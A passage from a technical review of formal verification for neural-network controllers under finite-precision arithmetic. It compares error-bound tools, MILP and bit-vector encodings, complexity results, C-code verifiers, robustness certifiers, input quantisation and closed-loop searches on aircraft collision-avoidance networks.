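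|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 12 | 12 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 49 | 44 | 4.9 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Unicycle (the car model described earlier) | 3,500 | 178 | 27 | 2.8 hours | 50 seconds |
| Rotational actuator | 20,800 | none | 13,158 | over 5 hours | 48 minutes |

Aster found no valid formats for three of the 18 controllers: two cruise controllers with 7 and 10 hidden layers and a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. With an allowed error of 0.001, it succeeded on all of the other 15, while Daisy failed on six. With an allowed error of 0.00001, Aster failed on one and Daisy on nine. The controllers came without error limits, so Lohar chose these, and the results therefore don't establish that the generated code is safe.

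The three failures come from loose ranges. To save time, Aster uses one range for all the values entering a layer and another for all its weights. If a layer has 20 inputs and its weights go up to 3, the computed range can grow by a factor of 60, and five such layers can expand it by a factor of almost 800 million. In the failed networks, some ranges reached about a billion, which requires reserving 30 integer bits even if no value that large ever occurs. Narrowing the range of one input to the aircraft network from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] let Aster succeed in 16 seconds.

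### Code for controllers with a safety proof

Nexus passes its proved input ranges and δ to Aster. With δ = 0.00001, Aster produced code for seven of the eight systems proved safe, with latencies between 14 and 63 cycles. With δ = 0.001, it produced code for five of the seven systems proved safe, with latencies between 12 and 40 cycles. Aster could not produce code for the cruise controller with seven hidden layers at either value of δ.

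Aster found no solution for the cruise controller with five hidden layers under the larger error limit but found one under the smaller limit. T S and colleagues had given the inputs only 20 fractional bits in the first case and 32 in the second. With 20 bits, the input error alone probably exceeded the larger limit once Aster's pessimistic estimate had magnified it at every layer. An "infeasible" result may therefore mean only that the user chose unsuitable settings.

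Aster can either write out every multiplication separately, which is fast but produces 62,000 lines for the rotational actuator, or use loops, which are compact but slow. Nexus uses nested loops with compiler instructions that mark which steps can run in parallel.

| Controller | Aster, written out | Aster, loops | Nexus, parallel loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 16 cycles | 36 | 14 |
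| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 58 | 162 | 39 |
| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | 99 | 273 | 63 |
| Airplane | 75 | 510 | 43 |
| Rotational actuator | compilation failed | 604 | 41 |

The last two rows show only the speed of the code, because Nexus did not prove these systems safe. Running steps in parallel doesn't weaken the error bound. The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, and neither do the multiplications within a neuron, so computing them at the same time gives the same results.

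Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used Daisy for their unlimited-time proofs because Aster is limited to 32-bit precision and its ranges are too loose for deeper networks. Daisy doesn't support matrices or loops, so they added a step that writes the network out in full before Daisy runs and another that restores the loops afterwards.

| Controller | Uniform word length | Mixed word lengths | Latency, uniform | Latency, mixed |
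|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot, δ = 0.25 | 32 bits | at most 17 bits | 68 cycles | 30 cycles |
| Cruise control, continuous, δ = 1.0 | 32 bits | 31–32 bits | 567 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions, δ = 0.01 | 32 bits | 29–32 bits | about 583 | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 42 bits | 6.2% fewer bits in total | 655 | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 42 bits | 5.2% fewer bits in total | 656 | 656 |

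The robot seems to benefit far more than the others, but its 32-bit version is only a starting point, with an error almost 50,000 times smaller than the proof allows. Much of the improvement probably comes from using that allowance rather than from mixing word lengths. For the four networks, Daisy needed a uniform format of 32 or 42 bits to prove the error bound. Mixing word lengths then made almost no difference to speed, even though the search took one and a half to two hours per network.

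Speed is hardly a problem for these controllers. At a clock rate of 100 MHz, 567 cycles take less than 6 microseconds, while the cruise controller in the reachability competition acts only every tenth of a second. The extra bits matter more for chip area and energy than for speed.

### Quantisation without a guarantee

Ordinary quantisation checks only average performance. Kresse and Lampert produced the 2-bit and 3-bit networks mentioned earlier by first minimising the number of bits for the weights and internal values, then the size of the hidden layers, and finally the number of input bits. At each step, they kept the average reward within one standard deviation of the 32-bit average.

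| Simulated task | Bits per weight and internal value | Bits per input | Average reward of 32-bit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3 | 4 | 6,300 ± 500 |
| Two-legged walker | 2 | 3 | 5,000 ± 400 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2 | 3 | 5,100 ± 900 |
| "Half-cheetah" | 3 | 8 | 11,100 ± 1,200 |
| One-legged hopper | 2 | 6 | 2,700 ± 700 |

For the hopper, an average of 2,000 would count as a match, although it is 26% below the 32-bit average. Kresse and Lampert note that people building real systems also need to consider safety, which the paper's rewards don't measure.

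The verified cruise controllers and aircraft networks use roughly 10 to 21 times as many bits per value as Kresse and Lampert's networks. The guarantee explains only part of this difference, because the tasks and networks also differ. In addition, Kresse and Lampert's training can produce a new function that suits low precision, while Daisy's code has to match a given function to within δ for every input. A proof about one of the 32-bit networks would not apply to its 2-bit counterpart, which was trained separately and needs its own proof.

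### How many of the bits are necessary?

For a short formula, the analysis adds few unnecessary bits. The robot's formula divides 1 by 0.01(p + 10), which can be as small as 0.1. At that value, the division magnifies an error in the divisor about 100 times. A hand calculation that allows for this gives word lengths of up to about 15 bits, close to Daisy's 17.

The result for continuous cruise control looks much more wasteful. If each value needed eight bits for its sign and integer part, a 32-bit word would have 24 fractional bits and a rounding error of at most 0.00000006. The total error would have to be about 17 million times larger to reach δ = 1.0. Either the computed ranges require many more integer bits or the computed errors grow enormously from layer to layer. Trained controllers rarely have cancellation on that scale, so loose analysis is the more likely explanation.

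Running the fixed-point code and a high-precision version on many inputs would help to show whether the bits are necessary. The largest difference found is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. If that difference were close to δ, the bits would be necessary, but if it were a thousand times smaller, a better analysis might save up to ten bits. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert report no such comparison.

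Training could also make the analysis easier. Hamadouche and Hussain train networks to keep their internal values away from the overflow limits, and describe this method as complementary to formal methods for choosing number formats. Smaller values need fewer integer bits, but a tool such as Daisy or Aster would still have to prove that the values stay small.

### What users still have to trust

A programming error in the tool that calculates the bound could invalidate the guarantee. Lohar mentions a separate program, FloVer, that can check certificates for Daisy's error bounds. Aster's solver needs less trust because anyone can insert the formats it chose into the constraints and check with exact fractions that the constraints hold. If the solver missed a more efficient solution, the code would still stay within the error bound. The steps that Teuber, Lohar and Beckert added around Daisy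 must also preserve the calculation, including every format and the order of operations.

The FPGA compiler then turns the C++ code into a circuit. All these projects used commercial compilers from Xilinx, and Lohar notes that the compilers' internal choices are unknown. The error bounds hold for the circuit only if it uses the number formats, truncation and overflow behaviour specified in the code. VeriPhy, by contrast, used a formally verified compiler.

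The latencies are also the compiler's predictions, not measurements on a device, and they can change a lot between compiler versions. For the airplane controller, Aster's code with loops had a predicted latency of 9,001 cycles in Lohar's experiments, but 510 when T S and colleagues used the same settings with a newer compiler. Kresse and Lampert's figures are also estimates, and they leave out the conversion of the inputs and the final activation function. A wrong latency doesn't affect the error bound, but the safety proof also assumes that the controller acts on time.

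## Can the deployed network be verified directly?

Splitting the work into a safety proof with an allowance δ and an error bound for the code has two weaknesses. It fails if any state has no margin, and it wastes bits if the computed bound is much larger than the real error. The alternative is to prove the safety condition for the deployed function r itself:

for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action r(x)

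The robot that can only drive forward shows how this can help. No δ above zero works for it, because its margin at the wall is zero. Suppose its code uses fixed point with 8 fractional bits, so the distance reading is P/256 and the velocity is V/256, where P and V are integers. In the formula v = 10 − 100/(p + 10), the sum is then exact and only the division rounds. Without rounding, V would be 2560P/(P + 2560), which is never more than P. Since P is an integer, rounding V to an integer can't raise it above P, so the robot never drives further in a one-second cycle than the distance it has read. If the reading is the true distance truncated to 8 fractional bits, the robot never hits the wall, however long it runs.

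This argument relies on the exact form of the code and on a motor that carries out its commands perfectly. Code that first multiplied p + 10 by 0.01 would round more than once and need its own proof. A trained network has thousands of operations instead of three, so a tool has to produce the proof.

### One fixed-point neuron as a set of constraints

Bit-precise tools translate every operation of the code into constraints and use a solver to search for a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the property holds for the code. Giacobbe and colleagues, whose results for 6 to 10 bits appear above, used bit-vector constraints, which represent each number as a string of bits and each addition or multiplication as a logic circuit. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) uses mixed-integer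 linear programming (MILP) instead. An MILP problem consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

One of their examples is a neuron with weights of 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25 and a constant of −1.36. Its four inputs are 8-bit numbers with different numbers of fractional bits. The code shortens them all to two fractional bits before adding them.

| Exact input | Fractional bits | Stored integer | After shortening to 2 fractional bits |
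|---|---|---|---|
| 3.473 | 5 | 111 | 13 |
| 6.675 | 4 | 106 | 26 |
| 11.81 | 3 | 94 | 47 |
| 24.71 | 2 | 98 | 98 |

With two fractional bits, the weight 0.25 becomes the integer 1. The weighted sum is 13 + 26 − 47 + 98 = 90, which has four fractional bits, and the constant becomes −21, so the total is 69. The output format has three fractional bits, so the code halves 69 and rounds 34.5 down to 34, which stands for 4.25. The exact neuron would give 4.40. The code then clips the result to the range from −128 to 127 and applies ReLU, neither of which changes 34.

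The additions and the multiplications by fixed weights are already linear. Rounding is not, and MILP solvers have no rounding operation, so Mistry and colleagues express it with two inequalities. If s is the total and the code shifts it by k places, the rounded result is the whole number q that satisfies

s/2^k − c ≤ q ≤ s/2^k, with 1 − 2^-k ≤ c < 1

In the example, s is 69 and k is 1. With c = 0.5, q must lie between 34 and 34.5, so it can only be 34.

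Clipping and ReLU each need a yes-or-no variable b. For ReLU, one standard form is

z ≥ 0, z ≥ q, z ≤ Mb, z ≤ q + M(1 − b)

where M is larger than any value that can occur. If b is 0, these inequalities force z to be 0, and if b is 1, they force z to equal q. Clipping works in the same way. Overflow that wraps round is natural in a bit-vector encoding but awkward in an MILP, so Mistry and colleagues support only clipping. They also support only activation functions made of straight pieces, which excludes tanh and sigmoid.

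The encoding includes the conversion of real-valued sensor readings to fixed point, where a violation can start. In a second example, a small network's exact output never falls below 2.09375 on the permitted inputs. With four fractional bits, the machine stores the input 2.09375 as 2.0625, and the output can also fall to 2.0625.

The constraints describe the arithmetic exactly, but the MILP solver's own rounding can still affect the verdict. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^-2B for words of B bits. For 16-bit words, this c differs from 1 by about 2 × 10^-10, far less than a typical solver tolerance of a millionth, so the solver might accept a result that is one unit too low. Choosing c separately for each shift avoids this. Bit-vector solvers make no rounding errors of their own because they work directly on bits.

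### How the two encodings compare

Mistry and colleagues compared their encoding with a bit-vector encoding on seven sets of problems, using 8-bit networks. The table shows how many problems each method failed to solve within the time limit. The limit was one minute for the small digit network, two hours for the two-stream networks and one hour for the rest.

| Networks | Problems | Unsolved, MILP on 1 thread | Unsolved, MILP on 8 threads | Unsolved, bit-vectors |
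|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, small | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Digit classifier, 10 hidden layers | 100 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Digit classifier, wide | 100 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Digit classifier from a verification competition | 15 | 3 | 0 | 15 (out of memory) |
| Vehicle collision predictor | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial two-stream networks | 81 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 180 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

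The MILP encoding was far better on the image classifiers, but only the last row concerns a controller. It covers 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, each checked against four properties that specify advisories the network must not give. The MILP encoding with eight threads was about 13 times faster on average on the problems it solved, but it left four times as many unsolved. Mistry and colleagues suspected that the solver was getting stuck in the wrong part of the search and were still investigating. An engineer who needs an answer for every property would benefit from running both methods.

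Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić improved the bit-vector encoding in 2021. The MILP encoding solved all 800 of their own image problems within three minutes each, while their improved encoding left 288 unsolved. The median times were almost the same, so the difference comes from the hard cases.

More recent work has extended MILP to floating point, where the spacing between numbers varies and an exact encoding is harder to write. Murray describes one such tool, FMIPVerify (2024), which encloses the rounded values in intervals of real numbers instead of modelling each one exactly. Its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

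### Is the problem harder than for the exact network?

For an exact ReLU network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as the problem grows.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that a version of the problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long, and computer scientists generally believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result seemed to mean that rounding makes verification fundamentally harder.

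Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that the increase has other causes. The 2021 result assumes a network with exact weights and a separate instruction to run it with a certain number of bits. It also allows bit-vector conditions, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. Alsmann and colleagues vary these two assumptions separately.

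| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the machine's format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format given separately, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately, any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, upper limit NEXPTIME |

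The second row follows from how quickly a violation can be shown. You name an input, run the code and look at the output. This may no longer be quick when the number format is a separate part of the question. Asking for 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits, but a single input may then be a million bits long, so even writing down a violation can take far longer than stating the problem.

For fixed point, Alsmann and colleagues get around this with an imaginary machine that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. It stores only the carries, the information needed for rounding and which ReLUs are active, so its memory stays small however long the numbers are. In floating point, adding two numbers with different exponents means shifting one of them, and the machine must store all the bits in between. A fixed exponent width limits the shift. Without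 that limit, they show only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, a larger class that allows exponentially long solutions, and leave open whether it is harder than PSPACE.

A controller normally has its weights in the machine's format and uses at most 64 bits, so the second row applies and verification stays in the same complexity class as for the exact network. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead, which is more optimistic than the practical evidence supports. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active, an exact network is linear and linear programming can check it quickly, but a fixed-point network still has an integer variable for each rounding, and these variables keep the problem hard.

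### Software verifiers on C code

General software verifiers model 32-bit arithmetic because they are designed to find bugs in ordinary programs. In principle, an engineer can give them the controller's C code with the safety property as an assertion. Manino and colleagues tested this approach on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight verifiers for up to 15 minutes per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%.

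| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

All ten of PeSCo's wrong verdicts were "safe". This error is worse than a false alarm, which wastes time, because it defeats the purpose of the proof. The ten errors occurred on networks that encode logic puzzles and use only ReLU, so difficult mathematical functions can't explain them.

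The tools did best on single layers of 2 to 10 values, where they gave correct verdicts 42% of the time on average. For every group of complete networks, the average was below 10%. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, solved 6 of 96 problems about networks that approximate a polynomial.

The benchmark includes 296 properties of three networks trained for control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, joining an aircraft formation and docking a spacecraft). CBMC gave correct verdicts for 80 of them, and the other seven tools gave none. Nobody has proved the 103 "safe" properties for the C code. Their expected answers come from verifiers that analyze the networks in exact arithmetic, so they could be wrong for the C code if rounding changes the result.

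The "unsafe" answers are more reliable because Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples on the C code. Across the control networks and a second group of networks from the same competition, counterexamples reproduced the violation for 206 of 208 properties. For the other two, none of the available counterexamples did. Rounding therefore rarely changed these verdicts, although rerunning counterexamples to exact networks can't detect violations that only rounding creates.

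Mathematical functions cause many of the wrong verdicts. The results of functions such as tanh depend on the software library, so a verifier can't determine exactly what a call to one of them will return. Some tools stop when they reach such a call. Others allow the function to return almost any value, perhaps within a plausible range, and report violations that can't happen.

Manino and colleagues tried to solve this by adding the source code of two mathematical libraries to the programs. With the MUSL library, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. But PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and ESBMC solved fewer programs because it had more code to analyse. A proof obtained this way also covers only the library used. Designers can avoid the issue by using ReLU.

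Newer versions of the tools have not improved steadily. Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the same programs, and the last five gave these results:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The hundreds of wrong "safe" verdicts in 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of one of ESBMC's proof methods, which nobody noticed until the first version of the benchmark appeared. Some other verifiers improved in 2026, after the organisers of the annual software verification competition included the new benchmark. Anyone relying on such a tool should at least test the exact version they use on problems with known answers.

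### A certificate that includes rounding

For larger floating-point networks, a bound on the rounding error is more practical than modelling every bit. Murray's certifier uses such a bound to prove a classifier robust within a distance ε of an input x. It adds two rounding terms to Tobler and colleagues' test, which requires the winning class to lead each other class by more than Kε, where K is the lead's Lipschitz constant in the exact network. With m(x) for the computed lead, the new condition is

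m(x) − Kε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at any input within distance ε of x. Rounding error enters twice, as in the earlier bound with 2δ, because the argument compares two computed outputs. The certifier also checks for overflow, as described earlier.

The worst-case values of E₁ and E₂ can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, an engineer can reduce these values by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic. The measured difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results at x, plus the tiny error bound for the 64-bit run, gives a much tighter bound on the error at x. The surrounding inputs are too numerous to measure one by one. For these, the engineer can take the sizes of the values inside the network from the 64-bit run at x and add the most they can change within the distance ε. This replaces a more pessimistic estimate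 of how large those values can be.

Murray tested the method on six classifiers and compared it with GPUPoly on five of them. GPUPoly is part of the ERAN verifier, which can also account for floating-point rounding. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the tool certified.

| Classifier | Murray's method, exact network | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
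|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
| Particle physics data | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 | not tested | not tested |

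Accounting for rounding only slightly reduces the share of inputs that can be certified, except on the photographs. Rounding error grows with the size of the inputs, while the sensitivity term Kε grows with the certified distance. The photographs have large inputs and a small certified distance, so the rounding allowance is about as large as the sensitivity term. The network's size doesn't explain the exception, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers. Width still matters somewhat. In tests on the physics data, widening each layer from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points with worst-case bounds. This is encouraging for controllers, which usually have narrow layers.

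GPUPoly loses more because it widens the result of every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's method keeps one allowance for the final lead. The comparison favors GPUPoly in some ways. Its own 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks, so Murray modified its 64-bit mode to include the 32-bit rounding of multiplications but not of additions. GPUPoly also had to cover a smaller set of inputs. However, all six networks were trained specifically to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which suits Murray's method. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding, and in 16-bit arithmetic, neither certified anything.

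Murray's new certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Murray's certifier first has to compute the layers' norms, which takes between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per network. It rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample.

Murray used Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the theory behind the certification condition, the overflow checks and the method for computing norms. The proofs assume some standard facts about norms. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python without a correctness proof, so a programming error could still produce a wrong certificate. Murray also found that TensorFlow, a widely used neural-network library, replaces very small results with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An extension of the theory covers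 processors that do this, but Murray has not checked it in Rocq.

A certificate for one input and its surroundings covers only a small part of a controller's input range. For a controller with four inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a certified distance of 0.01, covering the whole range with a regular grid takes 100 million certificates, or about 55 hours at 2 milliseconds each. The same approach would be infeasible for the drone network, which has 15 inputs. If the controller chooses between actions, certificates necessarily fail near the decision boundaries, where a separate argument must show that both actions are safe.

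### Comparing a quantised network with its original

A designer who already has a proof for the original network may prefer to show that the quantised version gives the same answers. CEG4N, introduced by Matos, Bessa and colleagues in 2022, alternates between a search and a verifier. The search looks for a network with as few bits as possible that agrees with the original on a list of inputs. The verifier then looks for any input in a given region where the two networks disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the search starts again. If it proves that none exists, the two networks are equivalent in that region. For a controller that chooses between actions, this proof can succeed only in regions away from decision boundaries.

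CoMPAQt, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), allows the quantised network to disagree with the original on some inputs. It computes an upper limit on the quantised network's confidence when the two choose different classes. If the confidence exceeds this limit while the system is running, the original would have chosen the same class. Otherwise, the system uses a network with more bits, so a controller would need enough time in each cycle to run this slower network. Murray points out that such comparisons treat both networks as running in real arithmetic. They cover the change in the weights and the deliberate quantisation, but not the floating-point rounding that remains in either network.

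### From safe outputs to a safe closed loop

Nearly all of these methods prove input-output properties, which don't by themselves show that the closed loop is safe. Proving closed-loop safety requires a property derived from a model of the plant.

Once a control envelope has been proved, the only remaining step is to check the condition at the start of this section, that the envelope permits r(x) throughout the invariant. Checking this for real code raises three difficulties. First, the envelope's condition refers to the plant's true state, while the code receives a rounded reading, so the constraints have to link the two, as Mistry and colleagues' encoding does. Second, the condition is often nonlinear, so an MILP solver needs linear approximations that err on the safe side, similar to those that Mosaic produces for exact networks. Third, a C assertion can express a nonlinear condition,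 but the program also evaluates the assertion in floating point, so it can hold when the true condition narrowly fails. The assertion therefore needs its own small margin.

Reachability analysis could also use direct verification. At every control step, the tool would compute the smallest and largest outputs the code can produce from the current set of states, rather than computing the exact network's output range and widening it by δ. A single bit-precise query can take minutes for networks like those used in aircraft collision avoidance, so even a 50-step proof could be slow.

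Direct verification removes the need for a rounding margin, but the proof still needs a margin for inaccurate motors and sensors. If the envelope already allows for a motor error of 0.01, adding 0.00001 for 32-bit rounding makes little difference, so the simpler method with an error bound is usually good enough. Direct verification is most useful for networks that use very few bits per number, because their rounding errors can be as large as the motor's errors.

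## Can safety be proved by limiting the controller to finitely many inputs?

The forward-only robot in the previous section reads its distance in steps of 1/256, so it has only 25,601 possible readings from 0 to 100. An engineer could run the code on every reading and check that the velocity is never higher than the distance. This avoids having to work out how the division rounds, because the machine's outputs already include every rounding error.

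Every digital controller has finitely many possible inputs, but usually far too many to test. One 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, and four together can take more than 10^38. Input quantisation lowers the count by rounding sensor values to a coarse grid before they reach the network. If q(x) is the grid point for the reading x, the controller computes r(q(x)) instead of r(x). The network's weights and internal arithmetic stay the same. Running the code on every grid point gives a finite table of outputs, so the proof no longer has to model rounding inside the network.

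### How many inputs a grid has

A grid with k values for each of d inputs has k^d points. The table below gives the time needed to run the controller on all of them at a million inputs per second. Jia and Rinard (2021) reached about this speed in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, using one processor core and a network with seven hidden layers.

| Number of inputs d | k = 10 | k = 40 |
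|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 7 | 10 seconds | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 330 years |
| 15 | 32 years | 34 billion years |

Faster hardware doesn't help much. With 40 values per input, each extra input multiplies the number of cases by 40, so a thousand processors make up for fewer than two extra inputs. The method therefore suits the aircraft networks, which have three to five inputs, but not the drone network, which has 15.

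Uneven spacing reduces the number of points somewhat. Christensen and colleagues use a horizontal grid of 32 distances, which are 25 feet apart close to the intruder and 8,000 feet apart at the far end.

### Checking a property of the network alone

Jia and Rinard tested the method on two networks they trained for horizontal collision avoidance. The smaller has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the larger has seven of 100. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and the grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. The property requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was a weak right turn. For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations.

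| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |
| The 60 grid points in the property's range | 0.002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |

Running the controller once on every grid point is enough to check any number of such properties. Most of the speed comes from changing the controller so that it rounds its inputs first, whereas ReluVal covers every real-valued input to the original network.

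Sixty points are also too few by Jia and Rinard's own definition. The property covers intruders at angles from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid has two angles in that range, −0.314 and −0.157. An intruder at −0.4, however, is closest to the grid angle −0.471, so the network receives an input from outside the range. The check has to include every grid point that a state covered by the property can round to, 90 in total. The extra runs would take almost no time.

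Jia and Rinard recommend running the check on the target implementation or an accurate simulation of it. Their timings come from a workstation that processed the inputs in batches, so they don't show how long the check would take on a flight computer. Repeating it there would be practical, since even at a millisecond per input the whole grid would take about 14 minutes.

### From grid points to true states

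Each grid point stands for a whole cell of true states in which the controller takes the same action. With a proved envelope, the condition becomes:

for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action r(q(x)) in state x

The engineer already knows the controller's action for each cell, but must still show that the action is safe everywhere in that cell. This proof involves the plant but not the network.

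Suppose the forward-only robot rounds its distance down to a whole number k and then applies its usual formula, which gives a velocity of 10k/(k + 10). The true distance is at least k, so with one-second cycles the robot is safe if the computed velocity is at most k. An engineer can check this by running the code on all 101 values of k. At k = 0 the output must be exactly 0, and at every other value the velocity is below k by at least 0.09. The robot then never hits the wall, provided that its motor is exact.

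If the controller used the middle of each cell instead of rounding down, it would command a velocity of 0.48 anywhere between 0 and 1, and a robot at 0.1 would hit the wall. Rounding down avoids this but makes the robot stop as soon as it is less than 1 unit from the wall.

The rounding step is itself a calculation and can put a state in the wrong cell. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996, so code that drops the fraction assigns 0.3 to cell 2 instead of cell 3. A proof can allow for this by making neighbouring cells overlap slightly and requiring both actions to be safe in the overlap. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give a general theory for controllers that receive only rounded states. The theory covers quantisers that don't always assign a state to the same cell, and establishes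 when a guarantee for the finite model also holds for the continuous plant.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran applied the idea to a complete closed loop, using the 45 networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. These are research networks, not the system that aircraft carry. Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft instead of the network's own inputs. In these coordinates the aircraft's motion during each one-second cycle is linear, so they can calculate it exactly for a whole set of states. Their search runs backwards:

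1. Divide all near-collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, into small sets.
2. For each set, calculate which states lead into it one second later under a given advisory.
3. Find the grid cells that overlap these earlier states, run the network once for each cell, and discard the cells where it gives a different advisory.
4. Repeat the search from the states that remain. If none remain, the near collision can't happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, it has found a path to a near collision.

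Starting from the near collisions keeps the search small, because the 500-foot circle has only about 1/15,000 of the area of the networks' operating range.

The first attempt covered all permitted speeds. Position steps of 500 feet, speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets to check. The search found near collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters using the original networks without input rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. The table describes four of the failures they found in the original networks, including two from later searches.

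| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow and they pass within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, but the network turns it back and they pass within 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network keeps ordering right turns, and the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart |
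| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right when the measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees |

The second case is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. The third is only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so a slightly different model of the aircraft could reverse the result.

Random testing would probably have missed the third case. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Batches averaged about 17 near collisions when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging, as in the third case.

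If a near collision in the rounded system disappears when the original networks control the aircraft in the same encounter, the search halves one of the step sizes and starts again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a near collision in the original one. A safety proof for the rounded system doesn't cover the original networks, so it applies only if the aircraft flies with the rounding included.

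They obtained such a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It covered 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the third case in the table.

The model assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. These assumptions favor the networks, which makes the failures more serious but the proof weaker. The search also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran explain that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

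Some rounding remains in the proof as well, because the search also calculates sets of aircraft states and solves linear programs. Bak and Tran don't describe any outward rounding for these steps.

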